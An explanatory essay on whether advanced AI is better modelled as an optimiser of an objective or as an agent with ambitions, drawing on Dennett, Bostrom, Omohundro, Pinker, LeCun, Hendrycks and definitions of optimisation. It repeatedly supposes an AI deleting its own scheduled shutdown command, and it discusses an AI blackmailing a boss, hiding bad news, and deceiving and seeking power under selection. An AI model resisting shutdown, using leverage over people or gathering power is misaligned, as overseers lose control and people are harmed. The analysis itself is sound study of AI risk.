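# Advanced AI as an optimiser of an objective or as an agent with ambitions

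## The question and the terms it needs

Anyone who forecasts the behaviour of very capable AI systems needs a simplified model of them, because nobody can yet fully trace why such a system does what it does. Two models are common in writing about AI risk. One treats an advanced AI as an optimiser, a system that reliably moves its surroundings or its output towards high scores on some objective. The other treats it as an agent with ambitions, which wants status, influence or rule for their own sake, as some people do. The two models often predict the same act for different reasons, so an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for the other.

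Suppose an online chess club uses an AI system to play correspondence games against its members, and the system has enough access to the club's server to manage the games. An engineer schedules it to shut down on Friday, and on Thursday the system finds the scheduled command and deletes it. Perhaps it wants to survive and would rather give orders than take them. Or perhaps it deleted the command because shutdown would lower its expected score. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the second explanation for a chess-playing machine, and it doesn't require the machine to fear death or want power. If the machine's goal is to play good chess, it has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while it is off.

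Some critics think the argument fails at the first step. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so blocking a shutdown could never be a way of reaching that goal. That seems right for a program that can only output legal chess moves. The objection is much weaker against the club's system, which can also run commands on a server, as many AI agents now do. Whether it holds for such a system depends on what the system's objective covers and whether the system can work out how a shutdown would affect it.

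### Judging a model by its predictions

A system is "best modelled" as an optimiser, or as an ambitious agent, if that model predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. A model can predict well without describing the system's internal mechanism.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea with the example of a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An opponent who wants to predict the machine's next move could trace the physical signals through the hardware or follow the program's instructions one by one, but neither is practical against a good chess program. The opponent does better to assume that the machine has certain information and aims to win, work out the best move on that assumption, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this third approach the intentional stance, and adopting it is a practical decision.

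*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) turned the intentional stance into a method for predicting behaviour. The forecaster treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and then what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The method works on people, clams and, in a limited way, thermostats. Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the fullest sense. A forecaster can use the method without accepting that conclusion.

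Both models of advanced AI apply the recipe, but they differ in the step about desires. For people, Dennett's default list of desires starts with survival, comfort and the absence of pain. For unfamiliar living creatures, an observer can get some idea of what they need from natural selection. There is no such list for an AI system, so the observer needs another basis for attributing desires to it.

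Success in familiar conditions does not settle which desires to ascribe to a system. Alex Mallen, in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training and radically different outcomes once the system is in use. For example, two systems may both delete the shutdown command, one to protect its games and the other to protect its position, but behave very differently once the games are over.

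Researchers disagree about whether a system's goals are anything more than a good fit between the system and a model of it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, take nearly the opposite view. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap is an optimiser, but the cap is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. The broader usage, which goes by what a system reliably brings about, is more convenient for forecasting, but the mechanism still matters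 as evidence. If a system internally computes how to reach a goal, there is more reason to expect it to keep bringing about the same outcome in untested conditions.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Any desires that an observer ascribes to an AI system have to be consistent with how developers made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the common method. A model is a network of simple units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The developers choose what counts as a mistake, but they do not write the finished model's goals, if it has any, into the code.

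Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model acts, a person or program scores the result, and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that led to more reward.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games, without giving it the rules. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. But it had learned to predict people, many of them mediocre players. Karvonen found that the model internally estimated the players' skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, strengthening the internal signal for high skill raised its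 win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The original rate may have been low because the random moves resembled weak play and the model continued in the same style.

AlphaZero, by contrast, learned without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) had it play against itself, starting from random play, and scored each finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, this time at full strength, and lost none. AlphaZero's training discouraged moves that led to defeat, whereas a losing move could be the correct answer for Karvonen's model if a human would have played it.

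### Four things that people call the objective

The sentence "Its objective is to win at chess" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion about AI goals comes from switching between these meanings.

It can refer to the score used in training. In reinforcement learning this is the reward, and behind the reward there is usually a loss, a number that the algorithm tries to make small. AlphaZero's loss for one position was

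l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. The network's probabilities for the possible moves are p, and π holds the probabilities that a longer search assigned to the same moves. The last term discourages large weights, θ, and c sets how strongly. The formula therefore penalises inaccurate forecasts and disagreement with the search. A network that accurately forecasts its own defeat gets a low penalty from the first term. Winning affects the formula only indirectly, through the result z and through a search that prefers moves with favourable forecasts.

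It can also refer to the instruction that a user gives. For example, the chess club might tell its system to keep games against beginners close. The system receives this instruction as text while in use. The instruction doesn't change the system's weights, and it may conflict with what training rewarded.

An observer may instead mean a utility function that summarises behaviour. A utility function is a set of numbers that represents preferences over outcomes, and someone who had watched thousands of games could look for numbers under which the system's moves are the best choices. Hubinger and colleagues call the result the behavioural objective and note that one is easy to find. Even a brick has one, which gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to everything else. A summary like that predicts nothing, so looking for the numbers is worthwhile only when they are much simpler than the behaviour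 and also fit games the observer has not yet seen.

Lastly, there is the goal that a system represents internally and uses to choose. Looking for one means examining the network's internals. The best-studied case is Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine trained like AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process board states up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a great deal with the position. These representations of future moves are something like a plan, but a goal would also need an internal standard for ranking plans. The nearest thing in Leela is the part of the network that forecasts the game's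 result.

These meanings differ in the chess network Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network's middle layers had found the winning move but its final output was a different one. The look-ahead was working normally. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's forecast was better for the winning move than for the move it chose. The training target would also have put almost all its weight on the winning move. Yet in about two thirds of the cases the network preferred a quiet move. When the researchers pushed its internal activity away from safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The puzzles were chosen because the network fails on them, and it was tested without the search that normally assists it. Even so, an observer who fitted a utility function to its moves would have to include a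 preference for safety that is not in the loss.

What a represented goal refers to also matters. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. The robot could easily raise the count without playing chess, but this would increase its utility only if its utility were the number in the register rather than the games it wins in the world.

Explaining the deleted command by saying "shutdown would lower its expected score" is incomplete until someone specifies which score. It can hardly be the training loss itself, because, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, the system's behaviour no longer depends directly on that loss once training is over. The explanation has to refer to the club's instruction, a goal inside the system or a pattern in its behaviour. Whether training gives the system an inner goal that matches the training objective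 is a separate question.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it seeks only because it helps reach another goal. In chess, taking the opponent's rook is instrumental to checkmate, and checkmate may itself be instrumental for a professional who needs the prize money.

Survival can be a final goal or an instrumental one. Most people seem to place final value on staying alive. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an artificial agent might place no final value on its survival and still protect itself, because it can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist. He extends the point to resources and several other things that are useful for very many final goals, a thesis called instrumental convergence. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for these tendencies because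 it suggests an inner urge like hunger. For example, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone in a modern society, but people don't have a drive to do it.

The distinction can change how we predict a system will behave. Suppose the engineer offers to hand the club's games to an exact copy of the system before Friday. Bostrom notes that preserving one running instance need not matter much for software that can copy itself. A system that protects itself only for the sake of the games therefore has little reason to refuse. One that values its own continued existence might refuse, though it is hard to guess how it would regard a copy.

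### Intelligence does not fix the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a sufficiently intelligent system would not necessarily come to want sensible or even recognisable things. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system could apply that skill to counting grains of sand.

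Bostrom acknowledges that the thesis has limits. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a system whatever goal they liked. The practical implication, as Tarsney (2025) puts it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power.

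*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals. It argues that intelligence in living things evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and that the stock example of a superintelligence turning the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic. This does not refute the thesis, because how evolved minds arose does not show that other combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. But it is a good reason not to infer that any goal is equally likely from the claim that any goal is possible, since the process that produces a mind, which for AI is training, may well favour some goals.

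The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which of the two models of advanced AI is right either. It removes one bad argument for expecting ambition, that a superior intellect would naturally want to rule. But it also allows a highly intelligent system to have ruling as a final goal.

### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

Bostrom pairs the thesis with a warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that lack them. Human minds vary little compared with the range of possible minds. He illustrates the mistake with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Old science-fiction magazines showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if any creature would find the women attractive. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or even reputation. On Bostrom's account, an artificial mind need not care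 about any of these for their own sake.

This does not rule out the intentional stance. Dennett considered applying it to creatures on another planet and called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it carries over only rationality, perception and action. The problem arises when an observer fills in the desires from human experience. An observer who explains the deleted command by a longing to give orders is doing this, unless there is separate evidence of the longing.

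The opposite error is to expect a stereotypical cold machine. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mechanomorphism in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov declared, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He apparently expected a machine without human intuition to play like a human who lacked it. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn in a way that he found "wonderful and extremely human", and the next year it beat him in a match. Deep Blue found moves like the pawn offer by searching through enormous numbers of positions, without any passion for chess or wish to prove itself.

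Forecasts about advanced AI can assume too much human emotion or too little understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AI systems will turn on humanity out of resentment at unpaid work, and also the idea that an AI will carry on with its task without ever realising that people would have objected. A system good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, but it might not care. The club's system, for example, could understand why the engineer wanted it off on Friday, feel nothing about it, and delete the command. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be indifferent to humanity and to pursue strange ends of its own, but that is a further claim that depends on what training produces.

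## Ambition as a wish for status or rule

Whether someone is ambitious depends on their final goals, which nobody can observe directly, so people usually recognise ambition from behaviour. Ambitious people measure themselves against rivals, and may accept a loss if the rival loses more. They react strongly to insults and honours, because their rank depends on how others treat them. They also keep seeking power when it no longer brings them anything else.

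Even a ruler who only wanted to stay alive might jail a poet for a joke about him, because mockery can spread and weaken a regime. So when a tyrant who already controls the army, the treasury and the courts jails the poet, he may seem ambitious without being so. His response to an offer of a guaranteed safe and luxurious retirement would reveal more. If he held power only for safety and luxury, he would accept.

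A career politician may behave in similar ways for a different reason. Suppose she has spent thirty years trying to win high office so that she can introduce a pension for disabled people. She watches her rivals closely and cares about insults that lose her votes. If she would step aside for a rival who offered to introduce the same pension and take the credit, office was an instrumental goal. Many real politicians would find it hard to say whether they would step aside, and people who seek office for decades as a means can come to want it for itself.

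A company can have rivals without being ambitious. One chess website can gain market share only if others lose it, but its directors may want a larger share only because it raises profits. They would then give some up if keeping it lost money. A founder who preferred losing money to coming second would be ambitious, and the company might behave as if it were too. Rivalry is therefore weak evidence of ambition, much weaker than how an agent acts once power stops being useful.

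The same test applies to the chess club's AI system, which controls the server while it manages the games. If it resists giving up that control after the final game, that is some evidence for the ambition model, although the system might only be keeping the server ready for next season.

### Dominance and prestige

Natural selection can produce a drive for rank in animals that compete repeatedly for the same resources. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich explain this in *Dominance in Humans* with the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology in which two animals compete for food. A Hawk fights for all of it, while a Dove shares with another Dove and gives way to a Hawk. Suppose the food is worth 4 units and the loser of a fight loses 10. Two Doves get 2 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 4, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which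 averages −3. Hawks do well while they are rare but hurt each other as they spread, and the population settles at 40% Hawks.

Animals do better if they follow a convention, such as being ready to fight when they reach the food first and giving way when they come second. Each then averages 2 units, and no fights occur. In that population a permanent Hawk would average only 0.5 and a permanent Dove 1, so the convention is stable. Size, age or the result of an earlier fight can serve the same purpose. When members of a group yield to each other in a consistent pattern, they form a rank order. High-ranking animals get more resources, so selection favours traits that help an animal compete for rank and judge when to submit.

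This history would explain the marks of ambition. Rank is relative, so rivals matter, and an unanswered insult may invite further challenges. A drive that evolved because rank was usually beneficial can also persist when rank brings no benefit.

Henrich and Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001) distinguishes human status based on dominance, which depends on force or the threat of it, from status based on prestige, which is deference that people give freely. In its account, selection favoured people who could identify the most successful members of their group and copy them. Copying someone well requires spending time with them, so learners came to flatter and defer to skilled people in return for their company. A weak chess player who carries a grandmaster's bags is deferring in this way. People tend to admire prestigious people and want to be near them, whereas they fear and avoid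 dominant people.

One person can have both kinds of status. A respected leader attracts followers and can then use them to punish opponents. But groups also restrain would-be rulers, and hunter-gatherer communities respond to bullies with ridicule, ostracism and sometimes execution. Zeng and colleagues disagree with researchers who conclude that force plays little part in human status. Their evidence includes research showing that infants of 6 to 10 months already use size and strength to predict who will give way to whom.

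Prestige matters for forecasts about AI because a system could gain a lot of it without any ambition. Chess engines, for example, didn't need to want prestige to gain it, since players defer to them for being better at chess.

### The argument from natural selection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who expect AI to seize power are describing themselves. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he accuses them of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Despots exist, he argues, because natural selection shaped the testosterone-sensitive brain circuits of one species of primate. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

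1. The drive to dominate is a product of natural selection.
2. Intelligence does not contain that drive.
3. Natural selection did not produce AI systems.
4. Therefore, AI systems will not want to rule.

The premise about intelligence has the best support. Chickens have pecking orders without being especially clever. Orangutans are very clever, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador add that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. An animal can therefore be intelligent without seeking dominance, or seek dominance without being especially intelligent. LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal to dominate others but do not make it want to. The comparison is imperfect because intelligence, unlike horns, lets an agent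 work out that control of a server would help with almost any task it has.

It is also plausible that natural selection produced the human drive, but the argument requires that nothing else could produce such a drive. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that he had always assumed roughly this, taking natural selection to be the only way, or at least the most plausible way, for selfishness to arise. But a developer could reward a system for outranking its competitors, and a language model might pick up ambition from the people whose writing it learned to predict.

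Pinker would reply that engineers can choose otherwise. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he says that a designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. The shmoos illustrate that great ingenuity and complete selflessness can go together, but not that the combination is easy to build. Developers train current systems rather than writing goals into them, so they may not know what goals a system has acquired, if any.

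AI systems did not evolve in the wild, but reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in that it keeps what succeeds and weakens what fails. In training, success means a high score from a person or program, whereas an animal succeeds by leaving more offspring, which often requires taking food and mates from others. A model can answer questions well without taking anything from anyone, so this difference supports Pinker, LeCun and Zador, though less so when the training task is itself a contest for resources.

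LeCun still held this view in 2023, when he told the Financial Times that intelligent machines would have no reason to compete with humans, as Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reported. In a social-media post, he also compared future AI to the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the boss's job. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence brings ambition. It is less reassuring about control, because an adviser who doesn't want the top job may still hide bad news to protect a favourite policy.

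### Heylighen's account of drives

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, supports the same conclusion with a more general theory of where drives come from. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he compares a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water, with a river, which does nothing to refill itself in a drought. He argues that they differ because a living thing must constantly rebuild its own parts and dies if the process stops. Natural selection has therefore equipped organisms with internal checks that steer them away from death. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous.

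In this account, dominance develops out of self-maintenance. Organisms need resources to maintain themselves, and those that compete for the same resources evolve a drive to acquire them and keep others away. In social animals this leads to pecking orders, and in humans to coups and wars between rivals for the throne. Heylighen argues that language models lack the foundation for such a drive because they produce answers rather than their own parts. If the electricity fails, a model stops, and data centre staff have to restore it. Users and developers also select models for usefulness, which he thinks makes the models more likely to flatter people than to dominate them.

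Heylighen gives a good reason not to expect a language model to have anything like hunger, or a desire for rank that grew out of hunger. His claim that an AI would take no steps to keep itself running is more doubtful for agents that can operate computers. Suppose the chess club asks its system to keep the website always online, and the system runs on the same server as the website. The system then has a reason to restart the server after a crash and to object when someone wants to unplug the server. This would be instrumental self-preservation, which needs no biological drive.

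### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI is subject to natural selection. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more survival and copying than others. Companies build many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones and abandon those that lose customers. Hendrycks expects competition among corporations and militaries to favour AI agents that deceive others and gain power.

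Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet most are friendly because breeders chose which dogs would have puppies and rejected those that attacked people. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to copy and release, and most customers want obedient ones. Competition between companies need not change this. Boudry's example is aviation, a fiercely competitive industry that became much safer because passengers cared about safety.

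But selecting for one trait can change another. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with populations of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before its task. The agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's.

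One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and their average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Another market ignored errors but charged agents 1 unit for each token, a short piece of text, that they produced. Those agents came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nobody had intended to make them worse at arithmetic. No agent knew the rules or received feedback, so the agents cannot have been pursuing the outcome. The experiment did not produce a desire for power, but it weakens the comparison with dog breeding, because customers who want obedient AI might not get it if they pay for speed or results and disobedience happens to help with those.

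Selection without human control would be a bigger concern. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), writing about "evolvable AI", distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AI systems that reproduced on their own could become selfish, dominant and very dangerous. They disagree with Hendrycks mainly about whether competition between companies is already that kind of process.

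Even in an ecosystem, selection would not have to produce ambition. Viruses evolve under strong selection, yet have no interest in rank. In the mathematical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a "self-directed" AI uses all its resources to copy itself, whereas an aligned one uses some to serve humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines a selfish trait as one that expands the influence of AI at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly, whatever it wants, if it helps people build smarter but less understandable AI systems.

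The Hawk-Dove game suggests that a drive for rank would also need rivals that meet repeatedly, something scarce to compete for, and fights damaging enough to make a rank order worthwhile. AI agents that bid against each other for computing power over long periods might meet these conditions, but a chatbot that answers separate users does not.

When language-model agents had to compete to survive in the simulations of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of their actions even at moderate pressure. When all of them survived but had to compete for mates, there were no attacks. The agents' aggression came from pretraining, so the result shows which situations trigger aggression but not how selection might create it.

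Boudry has since argued that the word "goal" is misleading here. In *What Does AI Want?*, he contrasts the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and belong to a self that tries to survive, with the narrow, temporary targets of AI systems. He therefore says that AI systems only appear to deceive, because nothing about a model's future depends on whether its lie succeeds. The useful part of this distinction for forecasters is the prediction that an AI's goals will lapse when its task or situation changes, since a lie has the same effect on the person who believes it whether the deception is called real or apparent.

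### A reason to acquire power

If all three premises are true, AI systems have no innate wish for power, but they may still seek it as a means to something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this objection to LeCun and Zador in 2019, with the example of a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

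LeCun answered that the robot would lose interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. That is correct for a task with a clear end, and it is how an instrumental wish differs from ambition. He also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But orangutans live mostly alone and have little to gain from dominance, so their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that would gain a lot from it.

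Zador objected that killing people is a strange way to protect a coffee delivery, and that it comes to mind only because humans so often resort to violence. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He may be right, but this argument is about which means an AI would choose, and it no longer depends on whether the AI evolved. LeCun's main defence had also moved away from evolution. He said that designers would build safeguards into the objective, just as carmakers fit brakes. Alex Turner, who studies power-seeking in AI, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is an AI's best strategy, or that training will teach it to seek power.

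One of Heylighen's own examples counts against his conclusion. He imagines a user who is about to lose his job and asks an AI for help. The AI searches for incriminating material about the user's boss, to blackmail the boss into letting the user keep his job. The blackmail would give the AI power over the boss, even though the AI had no drive to dominate anyone. Heylighen expects safeguards to prevent such obvious wrongs, and argues on computational grounds that no AI could pursue power as an all-purpose means to its goal.

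An AI without ambition can also serve an ambitious person. If a system takes all its goals from its users, as Heylighen believes, then a user who wants to rule can give it that goal. The system's lack of ambition would then protect nobody, and its obedience would make it more dangerous.

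## Optimisation as pressure towards an objective

A system without ambition could still change the world drastically, and some writers wanted a name for it that did not suggest a ruler or a person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that "superintelligence" was a misleading name for the beneficial AI he had in mind, and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

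*Really Powerful Optimization Process* (Davis, Grognor and greenrd) explains the purpose of this clumsy phrase. "Artificial intelligence" can suggest a humanlike mind, but a device with no feelings or other humanlike qualities could in theory still have drastic and precise effects on the future. An earlier version by Davis added that such an AI would not be "a successor-species to humanity, or a God to rule us all". The phrase also avoids arguments about whether machines can really think. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) points out that humanity would be just as dead if the machine that wiped it out were merely mechanical.

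Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he got the idea by comparing human intelligence, natural selection and a device he had invented for a story. Each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Natural selection does this without a mind, so the concept doesn't require feelings or a wish to rule.

But the phrase suggests that a single objective lies behind everything the system does, and a very capable system might have several objectives, or none that lasts from one task to the next. Whether calling a system an optimiser implies anything alarming depends on what "optimiser" means.

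### Counting bits

Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how small a target a process hits. An observer ranks the possible outcomes by how much the process prefers them, then counts those that rank at least as high as the one that occurred:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

Suppose the chess club's AI system chooses among 1,024 possible tournament timetables and picks the fourth best. Four of the 1,024, or one in 256, are at least as good as its choice. Since 256 is 2⁸, the system has exerted 8 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one chosen. Reaching the best millionth takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is a little over a million. If some outcomes would be more likely than others without optimisation, the calculation uses their probabilities instead of counting them.

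An observer can fit a ranking of outcomes to anything, even a brick. Thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and a mind that had wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) therefore counts a process as an optimiser only if stating its goal and its power shortens the overall description of events. Deep Blue meets this condition because it is easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. A brick does not, because its weight and shape are already enough to predict what it does.

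Shane Legg, later a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target can be trivial to hit. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of printing ten million binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two strings out of 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ qualify, so the output of a program a few lines long counts for 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Producing ten million digits that encode a pleasant song is much harder, but it counts for fewer bits because more strings qualify.

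Yudkowsky replied that the first task is easy only for someone who sees the pattern, and that someone trying strings at random would find it harder than the song. He reserves "intelligence" for optimisation power divided by the resources used. His reply is a reasonable defence of bits as a description of results, but someone who knows a system exerted ten million bits on one task still knows very little about how it will do on the next.

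### Scoring an agent across environments

Legg's own definition, written with Marcus Hutter, is about performance across many tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which here means a number indicating how good the agent's situation is. The agent's overall score is

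Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment in which the total reward can't exceed 1. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. K can't be computed in general, so neither can the exact score.

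The weights favour agents that expect simple patterns. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects simplicity as a basis for defining intelligence. The scores depend heavily on the choice of weights. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions worked well, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Deep Blue would outscore that program if the weight on chess were large enough.

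The formula places no limits on how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter describe the agent's goal as maximising reward, but a system that wanted something else would get the same score if it collected as much reward.

### Returning to a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, and continues to do so when disturbed. This definition requires neither an agent nor a reward. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Similarly, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house, the builders put up another.

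The definition applies to the whole system, builders and bricks together. It also replaces Yudkowsky's criterion, the improbability of the result, with whether the system would still have reached that result after a disturbance.

The three definitions give different verdicts on familiar things:

| System | Bits of optimisation | Score across environments | Returns to a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
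| Thermostat with a heater | 5 bits, if it holds a room within 1 degree when any temperature in a 32-degree range was equally likely | Very low, as it can do only one thing | Yes: the room warms up again after a cold draught |
| River | Many, if the ranking favours water on low ground, but gravity already predicts the result | Undefined until someone decides what its actions and rewards are | Yes, weakly: water thrown on the bank runs back, but a dam can stop it |
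| Natural selection | Very many, if the ranking favours organisms that reproduce well | Undefined, for the same reason | Often: a population can adapt again after a setback, but not after extinction |
| Chess engine | Many, as it wins against strong opponents | Very low, as it only plays chess | Yes, within a game: it adjusts to surprising moves, but not to damage to its code |
| Bottle cap | Some, but "it is a rigid lid" already predicts the result | Very low, as it does the same thing whatever happens | No: spilled water stays outside the bottle |

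The river passes Flint's test only as a ball rolling into a valley does. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, which increases with the range of disturbances a system can overcome. Natural selection sometimes doesn't optimise at all. When gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, the variants have no consistent ranking for selection to move up.

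The bottle cap example comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018), which uses it as a counterexample to definitions under which a thing optimises a score if the score is much higher than it would be without that thing. Without the cap, the water in the bottle would spill or evaporate, but the cap is only a rigid object. Filan accepted that Yudkowsky's condition about shorter descriptions excludes the cap, so he added a harder case, his own liver. The liver is complicated, and his bank balance would be much lower without it, but it is not optimising his bank balance.

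He later noticed that such definitions also fail in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that a system can be an optimiser without making the score higher than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a backup stood ready to take over the chess club's games and win them all if the club's system were removed. The system would still be playing to win, but removing it would not change the score.

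Flint responds to the liver example by treating the person and the surrounding economy as one optimising system, without singling out any part as the optimiser. On this view, asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. That works for livers, but forecasters need to know whether a danger comes from an AI system or from the company that runs it. In some systems, the part that optimises is separate from what it acts on. A robot that moves a vase is distinct from the vase, and changing a few bits of the robot's memory could give it a different goal, whereas no single part of a tree makes the rest of it grow.

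Filan wanted a definition based on internal mechanism, so that people could recognise an optimiser from its code before running it. Yudkowsky's condition cannot do this because it depends on the observer. Someone who could calculate every move of a chess engine in advance would gain nothing by ascribing goals to it. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search, so by their definition the engine is an optimiser regardless of the observer, while the cap, the thermostat and the river are not.

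### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) says a definition of optimisation limited to search leaves out some powerful systems. He distinguishes selection, which tries candidates and keeps the best, from control, which has to steer a single course of events.

In selection, a bad candidate wastes only the time it takes to test. *Control vs Selection* gives the example of finding a target with a teleporter that can visit any point in space and return. A heat-seeking missile, by contrast, is a controller. It has one flight, and each turn changes which turns remain possible. Its optimisation power is harder to measure, because an observer has to judge what would have happened on flights the missile never made.

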